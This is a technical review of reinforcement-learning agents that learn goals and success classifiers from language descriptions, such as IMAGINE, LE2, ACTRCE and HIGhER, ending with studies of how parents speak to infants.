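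A score of 0.98 is good enough for the classifier to replace a hand-written test for most purposes. The classifier is much less reliable on unseen goals, where it scores 0.64. If precision and recall were equal, about one in three reported successes would be false. The spread of 0.22 means some runs did considerably worse.

Both figures also depend on where the recordings came from. The 50,000 episodes came from an agent that had already trained alongside an object-based classifier. In *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL*, a companion paper to IMAGINE, Karch, Colas and colleagues (2020) first tried 50,000 episodes of random actions, but the classifier did poorly because some goals had very few successes. A good classifier and an agent that succeeds fairly often therefore each require the other, so in the full system the two have to improve together.

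### Sentences the partner never used

IMAGINE tests five kinds of generalisation with 64 goals that its partner never describes. Every word in these goals except "flower" appears in other sentences that the agent hears.

| What is new | Example | What the agent has heard about | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colour with an object | grasp red tree | Other red things, trees of other colours | 4 |
| A word | grasp red flower | Other red things | 8 |
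| A verb with a category | grasp any animal | Growing animals, grasping other things | 4 |
| A verb with an object | grasp any fly | Growing flies, grasping other things | 4 |
| A verb with a category that behaves differently | grow any plant | Growing animals, grasping plants | 44 |

After about 25,000 episodes, the classifier performed well on four of the five and failed on "flower". Because 44 of the 64 goals are about growing plants, an average over all the goals mostly reflects performance on those 44.

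"Grow any plant" was meant to be hard, since food doesn't make plants grow. It is hard for the policy, which at first brings plants food as often as water, but easier for the classifier. The classifier only has to recognise plants, which it can learn from sentences about grasping them, and detect a change in size, which it can learn from animals. It can judge success without information about what makes a plant grow, which is why it can train the policy to do something the partner never described.

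Karch and colleagues report less favourable results for a classifier trained alongside its policy. It seemed to generalise worse than the policy, especially to new pairings of a colour or a verb with an object. They caution that they calculated these scores on separately recorded episodes, so the scores may not reflect how the classifier performs on the states its own agent encounters.

The classifier fails on "flower" because the training descriptions never include the word. Flowers do appear in the scenes, and the agent hears "grasp any plant" when it picks one up, but the slot for "flower" in the LSTM's input stays at zero throughout training. The connections from that slot therefore never receive a correction and keep their random starting values. When the word later appears, it adds noise to the summary of the sentence, and Colas and colleagues report that this seems to disturb even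 the parts the agent knows, such as "red". They describe how the agent could match the unfamiliar word to the flower by elimination, since every other object has a name, but nothing in the classifier's training encourages that inference.

Pretrained language models remove part of this difficulty. Nair and colleagues encoded their sentences with one such model, distilBERT, and kept it fixed while the classifier learned. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 56% of trials with the original commands. Using an unseen verb ("rotate faucet left" for "turn faucet left") or an unseen noun lowered this to 51%, and using both lowered it to 47%. When nine volunteers reworded the commands creatively, for example as "Spin nozzle left", the robot succeeded in 46% of trials. With the same architecture trained from scratch, success was 40% on the original commands, 17% with both words changed and 21% on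 the volunteers' versions. The difference between the two encoders is large, although these figures include the robot's planning errors and so measure the classifier only indirectly.

The new words in that experiment were other names for things the classifier had already learned to judge, but "flower" names a type of object that no sentence had specifically mentioned. A pretrained encoder would presumably place it near "rose", which would be a better start than noise but might also lead the classifier to accept roses as flowers.

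### Relations between objects

Scoring objects separately makes some sentences impossible to judge, however much data the agent collects. Take "the cat is left of the dog", with the gripper parked in a corner and nothing moving. Measure positions from left to right and consider three scenes:

- The cat is at 0 and the dog at −0.5. The sentence is false, so a cat at 0 must score below 0.5.
- The cat is at 1 and the dog at 0.5. The sentence is false again, so a dog at 0.5 must score below 0.5.
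- The cat is at 0 and the dog at 0.5. Now the sentence is true, but both objects have the low scores that the other scenes required, and the OR returns 0.

No choice of network $f$ gets all three right, because the information that matters is in neither piece alone.

Karch and colleagues fixed this in the companion paper by giving the shared network two objects at a time, which makes six pairs from four objects. They relabelled their recordings with goals such as "grasp any right_of dog thing", which is true if the agent grasps an object that started out to the right of a dog. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.92 on the training goals that involve two objects and 0.97 on the two unseen ones. Two goals are too few to tell us much about generalisation, but the training score shows that the classifier can learn relations when it receives both objects together.

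The repair requires many comparisons, since ten objects make 45 pairs, and a relation among three objects, such as "between", would need 120 triples. More comparisons also make false positives more likely, because a single mistaken high score makes the OR report success. If each comparison has an independent 2% chance of such a mistake, a scene with three comparisons yields a false positive about 6% of the time, and one with 45 yields one about 60% of the time. Karch and colleagues note that a perfect OR is unaffected by the number of objects, but this holds only if the scores it combines are right.

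Pairs don't help with every kind of sentence either, because an OR only expresses "at least one". "Grow every plant" is false if even one plant hasn't grown, and "grow two plants" requires counting. Playground's grammar avoids such sentences, and its "any" always means "some".

### Events spread over time

IMAGINE's classifier receives the current state and its difference from the starting state, which is equivalent to receiving two snapshots. It cannot detect anything that happened in between and left no trace. If the gripper picks up the cat and puts it back where it was, the classifier's input is the same as if nothing had happened. Nair and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their classifier, which cannot judge "move in a circle slowly", and suggest training on whole video clips instead.

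*Grounding Spatio-Temporal Language with Transformers* (Karch, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2021) gives a classifier the complete record of each 30-time-step episode. It extends Playground with the verb "shake", references such as "thing left of table", and a past tense. "Was grasp red chameleon" is true if the agent held the red chameleon at some point and has since let go. The grammar produces 2,672 descriptions, about ten times as many as IMAGINE's. A scripted program generated 56,837 episodes, with at least 50 for every description.

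The classifiers were transformers, networks that can relate every element of the input to every other, in this case words to objects at particular moments. Karch and colleagues compared three ways of condensing the record. One version summarised each object's history and then combined the objects. Another combined all the objects at each moment and then combined the moments. The third related all the elements to each other at once.

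They held back 15% of the sentences of each type for testing. The versions that kept objects separate over time scored 1.0 on plain sentences about grasping, 0.96 on both sentences with spatial relations and those with temporal concepts, and 0.89 on sentences that combined space and time. The version that merged objects at each moment scored only 0.75 on the combined type, below a simpler LSTM baseline at 0.80. When all the objects share one vector, it is hard to tell which of them moved or grew. IMAGINE's flat classifier failed because of the same weakness, which suggests that keeping objects separate matters more than scoring them one at a time.

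A classifier could reach such scores by spotting key words, such as accepting any sentence about a cat when the episode involves a cat. To rule this out, Karch and colleagues tested the classifier on false sentences that shared an object or action with the episode. Scores fell by less than 5%.

Removing whole combinations of words from training was a much harder test. The better versions coped with unseen pairings such as "red cat", and with "grow" applied to plants. They did far worse when the new combination involved space or time, and results varied widely between runs. For example, the classifiers had seen "was" with other verbs and "grasp" in the present tense, but most of those that processed the sentence word by word scored close to zero on "was grasp". Karch and colleagues think these classifiers had tied "grasp" directly to whatever the gripper was holding and ignored "was". An agent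 trained on such a classifier could earn rewards for still holding an object it was supposed to have put down.

Condensing the sentence into one vector first, as IMAGINE does, raised the score on "was grasp" by 0.45 to 0.71 but lowered the score on the unseen relation "right of" by 0.14 to 0.20. Neither method was better throughout, so a designer who doesn't know which new sentences will come up has little basis for choosing between them.

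The experiment leaves out some difficulties. The classifier received exact positions and types instead of images, and no agent trained on its judgements. "Left" and "right" also had fixed meanings in the flat world. A partner standing across the table from a robot would have to decide whose left to use, and the robot would have to guess which one the partner meant.

Later systems work from images and video and have had far more training, but they still have trouble with relations and time. Many represent a picture and a sentence as one vector each in a shared space, then compare the two. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) reports that such models handle spatial relations poorly, and left and right worst of all. It also cites a proof that a shared space of this kind cannot represent spatial relations if it also represents what a scene contains, which attribute belongs to which object, or negation.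 How reliably vision-language models judge robots is a separate question. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) found none of 22 such models good at it across all tasks.

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) tested whether models noticed when videos had been tampered with. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model since replaced by newer ones, detected 91.3% of spatial anomalies, such as an inserted object, but only 30.6% of temporal ones. Moving from a small to a large version of Qwen2.5-VL raised the spatial score from 19.3% to 56.2%, but the temporal score stayed just under 3%. The models routinely described reversed actions as ordinary forward motion. Nair and colleagues had trained their classifier on reversed pairs of images to address this error.

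## Training the agent on its own learned reward

LE2 and IMAGINE train the classifier and the policy in the same run because each depends on the other. The policy produces the situations that the partner describes, and the classifier supplies the policy's rewards.

### One full cycle

IMAGINE's agent starts each episode by picking a goal from the sentences it has collected. Before it has any, it gives the policy a list of random numbers instead and moves about until it happens to do something the partner describes.

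Suppose the agent later picks "grasp red cat". The partner puts a red cat in the scene, and the policy chooses an action at every step. The agent stores each step as a transition, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. This time the gripper misses the cat and closes on a green tree. The partner says "you grasp green tree", and the agent stores the final state with a 1 for that goal and a 0 for "grasp red cat". It then goes back to its stored transitions and practises on them. Simplified from the pseudocode that Colas and colleagues give, the cycle is:

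```
for each episode:
    goal <- a known or imagined sentence (random numbers if none)
    act with the policy, storing every transition (s, a, s')
    heard <- the partner's descriptions of the final state
    add heard to the known goals
    store the final state with label 1 for each goal in heard
        and label 0 for every other known goal
    imagined <- new sentences composed from the known ones
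    draw a batch of old transitions
    for each transition in the batch:
        g <- a substitute goal
        r <- the classifier's verdict on g
    update the policy on the batch
    every 1,200 episodes, retrain the classifier
```

The policy update uses a standard algorithm called DDPG, which trains a second network alongside the policy. This network, the critic, estimates the total reward $Q(s, a, g)$ that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ while pursuing goal $g$. Training moves each estimate towards

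$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s', g), g)$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, where $\pi(s', g)$ is the action the policy would choose there. The policy then shifts towards actions that the critic rates more highly.

The stored transitions contain no rewards. Each time the agent draws a transition, it computes the reward with the current classifier, so when the classifier improves, the rewards for older transitions improve too. An early classifier error can mislead the policy for a while, but it isn't saved in the memory.

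### Relabelling with a learned reward

When goals come from a fixed list, hindsight relabelling usually picks substitute goals at random. If a state satisfies four of 192 goals, a random substitute earns a reward only about 2% of the time, so the policy gets little to learn from.

IMAGINE uses the classifier to search for better substitutes. For each transition, it scans 40 candidate goals and, with probability one half, chooses one that the classifier accepts, if there is one. The aim is to reward half of the transitions in every batch. If the candidates were a random sample of the 192 goals, they would include at least one of the four true ones about 61% of the time, so this ratio is achievable. The unrewarded half also matters, because a critic trained only on successes would rate every action highly.

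The agent also applies the classifier to states in the middle of an episode, so it can learn from picking up the cat even if it later drops the cat and the partner never mentions that it picked the cat up.

The search also makes the agent more sensitive to false positives. Suppose the classifier recognises every true goal but also accepts 1% of false ones. Among 40 random candidates there will be, on average, 0.83 true goals and 0.39 false ones that it accepts. About a third of the rewarded substitutes would then be wrong, even though the classifier is right about 99% of false goals. (A policy can also learn to seek out such errors, which is a separate problem.)

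### What it costs to learn the reward

Lair and colleagues measured how much performance the agent loses when it trains on its learned reward by training two versions of LE2's agent. One received its rewards from the true tests of success, and the other from its own classifier. Every 600 episodes, they tested both on all 51 goals, including any the agent had not yet discovered.

With the true reward, the agent reached an average success rate of up to 98%. The agent trained on the learned reward matched it on the easier half of the goals, then fell behind, but eventually mastered almost all of them. The classifier starts slowly on newly discovered goals, which may explain the delay. In one run, Lair and colleagues tracked the goal "move the magnet to the bottom right area" and found that the policy improved directly after the classifier did.

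In this small world, with a partner that gives exhaustive descriptions, learning the reward therefore slowed training but barely reduced the agent's final skill. IMAGINE's results are consistent with this. Its agent succeeded in 95% of attempts at goals that the partner describes, tested in newly generated scenes, but Colas and colleagues did not compare it with an agent trained on the true reward.

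### Choosing what to practise

LE2 has two rules for choosing goals, one for acting and one for learning from memory. When the agent acts, it favours goals that are likely to produce rare descriptions. The rarity of a goal is 1 divided by the number of times the agent has achieved it, and the value of aiming at goal $g_t$ is

$$\text{value}(g_t) = \sum_i p(g_i \mid g_t)\cdot \text{rarity}(g_i)$$

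where $p(g_i \mid g_t)$ is how often the agent has recently achieved $g_i$ while aiming at $g_t$. The agent chooses goals in proportion to their value, apart from a fixed share of choices that it makes at random.

For example, suppose the agent has moved its hand to the right 1,000 times, grasped the magnetic stick 100 times, and grasped the magnet, which requires the stick, five times.

| Goal aimed at | Hand moves right (rarity 0.001) | Stick grasped (rarity 0.01) | Magnet grasped (rarity 0.2) | Value |
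|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the hand to the right | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0.0009 |
| Grasp the magnetic stick | 50% | 60% | 2% | 0.0105 |

The agent would aim for the stick almost 12 times as often as for the movement to the right. More than a third of the stick's value comes from the magnet, which the agent grasps in only one of 50 attempts. So the rule steers the agent towards goals that may lead to harder ones, and no one has to specify which goals those are.

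The second rule applies when the agent relabels old transitions. A transition often satisfies several goals, and the agent favors those on which its success rate has recently changed most. The size of this change is called absolute learning progress. To measure its success rate, the agent regularly tests itself without the random noise it adds to its actions while exploring. Its success rate doesn't change on goals it has mastered or cannot yet influence, so it rarely picks them. Drops in success count as much as gains, so the agent returns to goals it is starting to forget.

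Lair and colleagues show the agent's interest moving from easy goals to hard ones, but they don't report a run without the two rules, so their results don't reveal how much the rules contribute. Better evidence for the second one comes from Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*. Their agent, DECSTR, controls a simulated robot arm and learns to arrange three blocks. It sorts its goals into five groups by when it discovered them and chooses group $i$ with a probability proportional to

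$$|\Delta_i| \times (1 - S_i)$$

where $S_i$ is the group's recent success rate and $\Delta_i$ is the change in it. If two groups have both improved by ten percentage points, one from 80% to 90% and the other from 20% to 30%, the agent picks the second seven times as often. When Akakzia and colleagues replaced this rule with a uniform choice among known goals, the agent did significantly worse.

IMAGINE's agent chooses uniformly. Its way of moving beyond easy goals is to compose new ones.

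### Composing goals by swapping words

The agent looks for pairs of sentences it knows that differ in exactly one word. "Grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" are such a pair, so it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. It can then turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", a goal that nobody has described to it. Colas and colleagues took the idea from construction grammar, a theory in which children first imitate whole phrases and then discover which words can fill the same slot.

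The method has no test of meaning. "Go left" and "go top" make "left" and "top" interchangeable, so "go bottom left" produces "go bottom top". From the 192 sentences that the partner uses, word swapping creates 136 new ones:

| New sentences | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable goals that the partner never describes | grow green tree | 56 |
| Growing furniture, food or water | grow red lamp | 56 |
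| Places that make no sense or have no test | go bottom top | 16 |
| Things with two colours | grasp red blue thing | 8 |

The 56 achievable goals cover 87.5% of the 64 that Colas and colleagues held out for testing. The missing eight all contain the word "flower", which the agent has never heard and so cannot swap in. The paper reports that 45% of the imagined goals are achievable (the method's precision), but 56 of 136 is 41%, which matches the paper's list of 80 unachievable sentences. Even if four of these, such as "go right bottom", counted as real goals in the wrong word order, precision would be 44%.

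Sigaud and colleagues call the imagined sentences truly creative because they are both new and appropriate. The sentences are new to the agent, but fewer than half are appropriate, and the designers had already listed every one that the agent can achieve.

Once imagination begins, the agent draws half of its goals from the imagined set. If it samples that set evenly, it spends about 29% of its episodes on impossible goals. Imagination still raises its success rate on unseen goals from 51% to 76%. Agents with imagination also handle objects in more varied ways. For example, they bring food and water to furniture, which Colas and colleagues compare to a child trying to feed a doll.

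To find out which properties of the imagined goals mattered, Colas and colleagues replaced word swapping with other sources:

| Source of imagined goals | Success on unseen goals, compared with no imagination |
|---|---|
| Word swapping | Higher |
| A perfect list of the 64 unseen goals | Higher, about the same as word swapping |
| Half of the sentences from word swapping | Higher |
| Word swapping plus 80 random strings of words | No significant difference |
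| Random strings of words only | No significant difference |

Unexpectedly, the agent did about as well on plant goals it had imagined as on similar ones it had not. It did better on both than an agent without imagination. Practicing "grow green tree" apparently also helps with "grow blue bush".

Word swapping matches a perfect list, but adding 80 random strings removes the measurable benefit. This is harder to explain, because by the same arithmetic the extra strings raise the share of episodes spent on impossible goals only from 29% to 37%. The kind of impossible goal may matter more than the number. An agent trying to grow a lamp still practises carrying water to an object, which growing a tree requires, while a random string of words does not require any particular behaviour. The paper does not test this explanation.

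### How the agent learns that plants need water

Most of the improvement on unseen goals comes from those about growing plants, since the partner never describes a plant growing. Plants grow only with water, while animals grow with either food or water.

Before it starts imagining goals, Colas and colleagues' agent brings food to a plant about as often as it brings water when asked to grow it. This is a sensible guess, since both make animals grow and nothing the agent has heard suggests that plants are different. But only water makes plants grow, so the agent succeeds about half the time.

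Word swapping then produces goals such as "grow green tree", and the agent starts practising them. The classifier returns 1 when the agent brings water, because the tree grows, and 0 when it brings food, because the tree stays the same size. The policy gradually shifts towards water, and success on these goals rises above one half. Colas and colleagues call this behavioural adaptation.

The partner does not describe growing plants, but this creates no false labels because the agent has never heard sentences about it. The partner even helps by adding water and not food when the goal involves a plant. The agent still has to learn to carry the water to the plant, but it seldom has the wrong supply available while practising.

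This kind of learning works only if the classifier generalises better than the policy. Let $t$ be the probability that the classifier gives a reward when a plant has grown, and $f$ the probability that it gives one when the plant has not. Bringing water then earns $t$ on average and bringing food earns $f$, so the advantage of water is

$$t - f$$

Because the classifier detects a change in size, $t$ is high and $f$ is low. If it had instead learned that growing means having food or water next to the object, it would reward both supplies equally. The difference would be zero, and practice would reinforce the policy's mistake.

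Imagination can add little where the policy already generalises well. Before imagination begins, the policy does very well on three of the other kinds of unseen goal, such as "grasp red tree". A companion study to IMAGINE suggests that the classifier may generalise worse than the policy on these goals. If so, the classifier could make the policy worse.

A rough calculation shows how much the overall result depends on plants. If the agent always succeeded on the 12 goals of those three kinds, never on the eight with "flower", and half the time on the 44 about plants, its average would be 53%, close to the 51% that agents without imagination achieved. To reach 76% under the same assumptions about the other goals, it would have to succeed on 83% of attempts at the plant goals. The main result therefore largely reflects one successful generalisation, repeated across many similar sentences.

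An agent needs more than a good classifier. Colas and colleagues also trained agents with the object-based classifier but a flat policy, which takes the whole scene as a single list. These agents succeeded on 15% of attempts at unseen goals with imagination and 17% without it, not a significant difference. They had the same kind of reward available for bringing water to plants, but what they had learned carried over too little between objects for them to use it. Even on the goals the partner describes, their success rate was only 40%.

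### What later agents changed

Later agents still set their own goals and relabeled their attempts, but many did not learn the reward from descriptions. DECSTR learns its skills before it receives any language. It has two built-in relations, "close" and "above", which produce nine yes-or-no facts about three blocks. A goal specifies whether each fact is true or false, and the agent rewards itself when all nine match. It discovered and mastered all 35 physically possible arrangements.

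Afterwards, a simulated partner describes one change in each of 5,000 episodes, and the agent learns to turn a sentence into arrangements that would make it true. For "Put red close to green", it might build a pyramid or a stack with the blue block on top. If the first attempt fails, the agent can try another arrangement. It carried out 89% of instructions at the first attempt and 99% within five.

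Akakzia and colleagues compared DECSTR with a version of IMAGINE that had a perfect reward but no imagination. The IMAGINE agent succeeded on 76% of the instructions, and further attempts didn't help because it never learned to stack blocks. The comparison may be uneven, because they report training this agent for 14,000 episodes, while DECSTR needed about 1.2 million to reach 95% success on its own goals.

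Akakzia and colleagues argue that writing a few relations takes less expert knowledge than writing a list of goals with a reward for each. This is true for blocks, but no description could teach DECSTR the meaning of a word that its built-in relations don't cover, such as "grow".

A successor called GANGSTR let the partner help choose goals. According to Sigaud and colleagues, the partner first suggests a goal at the edge of what the agent has discovered, and if the agent reaches it, suggests another just beyond. The agent remembers both goals and practises them alone. It learned best when the partner chose the goals in a moderate share of episodes, rather than in all or none.

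Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) used a far longer list of goals in *MAGELLAN*. They trained a small language model to act in a text version of Playground with 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible and only 0.1% involved growing carnivores. An agent that tracks its progress on each goal separately needs far too many attempts to find the few worth practising. Gaven and colleagues instead trained a second copy of the language model to predict the agent's chance of success from the wording of the goal and the scene. They measured learning progress as the change in this prediction over time. A result on one goal also updates the prediction for similar goals.

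This was the only method that reached 90% success in every category without experts first sorting the goals into groups. It addresses a difficulty that IMAGINE left open, since Colas and colleagues had suggested using learning progress to choose among imagined goals. But the environment supplies the reward here, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work with the less reliable rewards of a learned classifier.

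Language models can also propose the goals. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes recent systems that use a model to generate training problems, then filter them by how interesting they are, by the rewards they produce or by running a program that checks the answers. IMAGINE had no such filter, so it practised impossible goals such as growing lamps.

But a language model may choose a narrower range of goals than a person would. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game where the player repeatedly chooses one of six potions and tries to discover its recipe. People gradually explored and learned, each in their own way. Most models either kept repeating one recipe that worked or did surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model differed little. Asking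 the models to reason step by step, or to answer as a student would, helped only slightly. The five models date from 2025 or earlier, but a newer one, GPT-5.4, led to the same conclusions when it played the original online version.

Relabelling has moved from simulated grippers to real robots. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to robot policies that take camera images and an instruction as input. The standard training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same instruction, and learns nothing when all eight fail. In those cases, a vision-language model described what the robot had done instead in one of the failures, such as putting the tape in the bowl when the instruction was about a green container. The model then scored all eight attempts against the new instruction.

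In simulation, this method matched the best performance of the standard algorithm with about a fifth of the attempts. On a real arm, its success rate rose from zero to 56% after 160 attempts, compared with 22% for the standard algorithm. Changing only the wording of the instruction, or only the rewards, gave little improvement. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions between groups and changed nothing else, success at closing a microwave fell from 94% to zero. The benefit therefore depends on matching each instruction to what the robot did.

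Unlike DDPG, the algorithm in this experiment is designed to learn from actions that the policy chose for the current goal, so relabelling requires a correction. The exact correction multiplies together one ratio for each step so far, and over a long attempt the product shrinks to a median of about $2 \times 10^{-12}$. Xu and colleagues instead correct each step separately, which introduces a small bias but keeps training stable.

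*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies relabelling to language models that use websites and software tools. If a model searches for a supplier below a certain price and finds one just above it, the search is still a good example of how to find that supplier. One language model writes a new goal for the failed attempt, and a second must confirm from the record that the attempt achieved it. This check and a filter that discards badly flawed attempts together cut the share of wrong labels from 5.9% to 2.9%. Models trained on both the successes and the relabelled failures did 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points better on new tasks than models trained on the successes alone.

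## How instruction-following agents differ

Xu and colleagues trained robots to follow instructions, and Ding trained web-browsing language models to do the same, but the robots and models also learned from descriptions of their failures. The usual contrast between following instructions and learning from descriptions conflates three questions: who chooses the goal, who or what judges success, and whether the partner speaks before or after the attempt.

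### Goals, judges and timing

| Agent | Who chooses the goal | What judges success in training | When the sentence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-follower, 2017–2019 | The environment's program | A coded test | Before |
| AGILE and LC-RL | The environment's program | A reward learned from expert data | Before |
| ACTRCE | The environment's program | A coded test | Before, and again after |
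| LE2 and IMAGINE | The agent | A classifier learned from descriptions | After |
| Nair and colleagues' robot | A person, once training is over | A classifier learned from descriptions | After |

IMAGINE differs from a standard instruction-follower in all three columns, but the other rows show that the answers can vary separately.

Nair and colleagues' robot most clearly combines learning from descriptions with following instructions. Once its classifier had learned from the workers' descriptions, the robot took commands from people and used the classifier to pick actions likely to fulfil them. "Open the left drawer" was a description during training and an instruction afterwards. IMAGINE's agent can also follow instructions, because its policy works the same way whether the agent or a person chose the sentence. Colas and colleagues chose the goals themselves when they tested the agent.

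### The standard instruction-follower

Instruction-following agents from 2017 to 2019 typically receive a sentence at the start of each episode. A neural network turns the sentence and the agent's observation into vectors, and the policy uses both to choose actions. The environment's code then checks the result. If the instruction is "go to the green torch", the code looks up which object the agent touched and returns a reward of 1 if it was a green torch.

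Luketina and colleagues note that most of this research used sentences from simple templates rather than instructions written by people, because reinforcement learning needed so much data.

Their survey separates language-conditional tasks, which an agent can't do without understanding language, from language-assisted tasks, where language only makes learning easier. An instruction to go down the ladder and walk right is part of the task. A game manual's remark that a key opens doors of its own colour only helps the player, who could find this out by trying keys. The two categories can overlap. IMAGINE's task is language-conditional because its goals are sentences. When an agent already has a coded reward, descriptions after the fact are closer to assistance, because the reward defines the task and the descriptions help the agent learn it.

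### ACTRCE: instructions before, descriptions after

*ACTRCE*, by Harris Chan, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues, adds descriptions of achieved outcomes to an ordinary instruction-following agent. In the main experiments, the agent moves around a room in the video game Doom. It receives raw images and can turn left, turn right or go forward. An episode ends when the agent reaches any object, or after 30 steps.

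Suppose the instruction is "go to the armor" and the agent reaches the blue torch. The game gives it a reward of 0. A teacher, which is a program with access to the game's internal state, then tells the agent that it has done what "go to the blue torch" asks. The agent stores the attempt as if it had been heading for the torch all along, with a reward of 1. In simplified form, the algorithm is:

```
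for each episode:
    instruction <- drawn from the wanted instructions
    act on the instruction until the episode ends
    for each teacher:
        advice <- a sentence about the final state
        store the attempt with the advice as its goal
            and reward 1 if the advice is true, 0 if not
    update the policy on a batch of stored attempts
```

The rewards of 0 come from a teacher who names something the agent did not achieve. Chan and colleagues found this negative advice necessary for training. In the Doom room, the teacher picks an object that the agent didn't reach and an instruction that fits that object but not the one the agent did reach. Otherwise, if the room also had a red torch, the teacher could tell an agent standing at a blue torch that it had failed to "go to the torch".

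Unlike IMAGINE, ACTRCE doesn't need exhaustive descriptions, because failures are stated outright. The teacher gives one of several possible true descriptions, and the agent draws no conclusion from the ones left out.

How much the advice helps depends on how often the agent succeeds without it. These are the success rates of the same learning algorithm with and without advice, averaged over two runs:

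| Task in the Doom room | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reach one named object among five scattered ones | 73% | 83% |
| Reach one among seven, in a larger room | 8% | 80% |
| Reach two named objects among five, all in view at the start | 11.5% | 97% |

With five objects, the agent apparently reaches the right one by luck often enough to learn from the game's reward alone. With seven objects and more floor to cross, it usually doesn't, and it learns only when it also gets descriptions of its failures.

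The two-object task uses composed instructions, such as "go to the red torch and go to the pillar". Chan and colleagues used it to test whether expressing goals as sentences matters. They gave one agent an arbitrary code (a one-hot vector) for each instruction instead of its words. This agent had the same advice but succeeded only 24% of the time, compared with 97% for an agent that learned to read the sentences from scratch and 88% for one with a pretrained sentence encoder. With arbitrary codes, the agent can't apply what it learns about "red torch and pillar" to "red torch and armor". The agents that read the words also succeeded on 83% and 62% of composed instructions they had never practised. Two runs are too few to rank the two encoders, but the gap between either of them and the 24% agent is unlikely to be due to chance.

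On the seven-object task, all three agents reached 80%. With a few dozen separate goals, hindsight relabelling works as well with codes as with words, and language becomes useful when goals share parts.

When the teacher gave advice only during the first 1% of training frames, the agent that learned to read from scratch still reached 73% on the seven-object task, compared with 80% with advice throughout. On unfamiliar instructions, it reached 66% instead of 76%. But this agent still had the game's coded reward after the advice stopped. The early advice probably helped it succeed often enough to learn from that reward. An agent without a coded reward would also have to learn a reliable test of success from those early sentences.

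Chan and colleagues also tried describing outcomes that nobody wanted. In a small grid world, the agent had to reach a tile of a given colour, and stepping on lava ended the episode. With six lava tiles on the grid, an agent whose teachers described only wanted goals succeeded 63% of the time. When a teacher also described the accidents, as in "reach red lava", the agent succeeded 80% of the time. Agents that first trained for five million frames on descriptions of lava alone later learned the wanted goals faster than agents without this training. Walking to a lava tile takes much the same skill as walking to any other tile, so describing a bad outcome can help the agent reach wanted goals, though it also teaches the agent to walk into lava when asked.

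### HIGhER: an agent that writes its own descriptions

ACTRCE's teacher is still a hand-written program. Chan and colleagues point out that replacing it completely would take two learned parts, one to determine whether a sentence is true of a state and one to generate a true sentence about it. LE2 and IMAGINE learn the first part, and the agent in *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) learns the second.

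One method for training instruction-following agents relies on the fact that an instruction becomes a true description of the result once the agent has carried it out. If the instruction is "fetch a tiny light blue ball" and the environment confirms success, the agent has a final scene and a sentence that describes it. The agent uses these pairs to train a generator that takes a scene and writes the matching sentence. After a failure, the generator writes an instruction that the attempt would have fulfilled, and the agent stores the attempt under that instruction as well.

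The test world was a 10 by 10 grid with ten objects, each with a type, colour, shade and size. Without relabelling, the agent succeeded only 10% of the time after five million steps. An agent with a perfect describer quickly reached about 40%, and HIGhER came close. HIGhER began using its generator after 1,000 successes, when the generator wrote the correct instruction less than a fifth of the time. Its accuracy eventually reached 78%. As the policy improved, it produced more successes for training the generator, and the generator's better instructions improved the policy in turn. Leaving aside attempts that ran out of time, relabelled failures fell from 40% of the agent's memory to 15%, while real successes rose from 10% to 60%.

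Surprisingly, even such a poor describer helps. Cideron and colleagues investigated this by adding errors to a perfect describer's sentences. When each of the four attributes had a 50% chance of being wrong, the agent still did 80% as well as with perfect descriptions, although only one sentence in 16 would have been entirely right. A typical sentence still had two correct attributes, and on average 1.7 were enough to single out an object. The agent may not tolerate errors as well when one wrong word reverses a sentence's meaning, such as "open" for "close".

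HIGhER can't learn to write instructions like "do not pick the red ball" or "pick the red ball or the blue key", because one success doesn't show what else would have counted as success. It also can't start until the agent has succeeded a few times, whereas ordinary hindsight relabelling works even if every attempt fails.

Cideron and colleagues stress that their method needs no expert, only signals from the environment. Those signals are the coded reward, so someone has still written a test for every instruction. *ETHER* (2023) restates the algorithm with two reward functions. The environment provides one while the agent acts. The other scores stored attempts during learning and can be a perfect test or a learned one. A success classifier could serve as the second, but HIGhER would still need the environment's reward to determine which instructions its agent had carried out.

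### What parents say to infants

The case for IMAGINE's describing partner rests partly on Colas and colleagues' claim that parents teach language largely through descriptions and rarely through commands followed by rewards. Researchers who have counted what parents say to infants have found some support for the point about rewards, but also a great many instructions.

*Communicative function in child directed speech* (Zhao, Serratrice and colleagues, 2024) analysed recordings of 59 mothers in the United Kingdom playing with infants aged 10 to 12 months. The mothers were of Bengali, Chinese or English heritage. In all three groups, the most common kind of utterance directed the infant's current activity, as in "give it to Mummy". These directives made up 15% of what the English-heritage mothers said and 29% of what the Bengali-heritage mothers said. Statements about something mother and infant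 were both attending to came second in the English- and Chinese-heritage groups, at 11% and 14%.

Vogt, Mastin and Schots (2015), in *Communicative intentions of child-directed speech in three different learning environments*, found even more instructions. They filmed families and classed 34% of utterances to Dutch 18-month-olds as imperatives, compared with 57% in urban Mozambique and 67% in rural Mozambique. However, their category includes comments on what the child is physically doing, such as "step, step, step" to a child learning to walk, which are closer to descriptions than to orders.

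Other studies have found more statements than instructions in parents' speech. In *Parent Speech in Free Play Is Guided by Infant Attention*, Mahlke, Venkatesan and Mani (2026) studied 31 German parents playing with their children, who were about 18 months old, and counted an average of 26 declaratives and five imperatives per pair. They included only talk about the toys, and the families came from a database of mostly university-educated parents. How often parents give instructions also varies with the parent and the child's age. In *Beyond the Words*, direct requests made up 21.5% of what mothers said to their infants but 6.7% of what fathers said. In *A Preliminary Longitudinal Study on Infant-Directed Speech (IDS) Components*, mothers gave more instructions when their infants were nine months old than when they were three months old.

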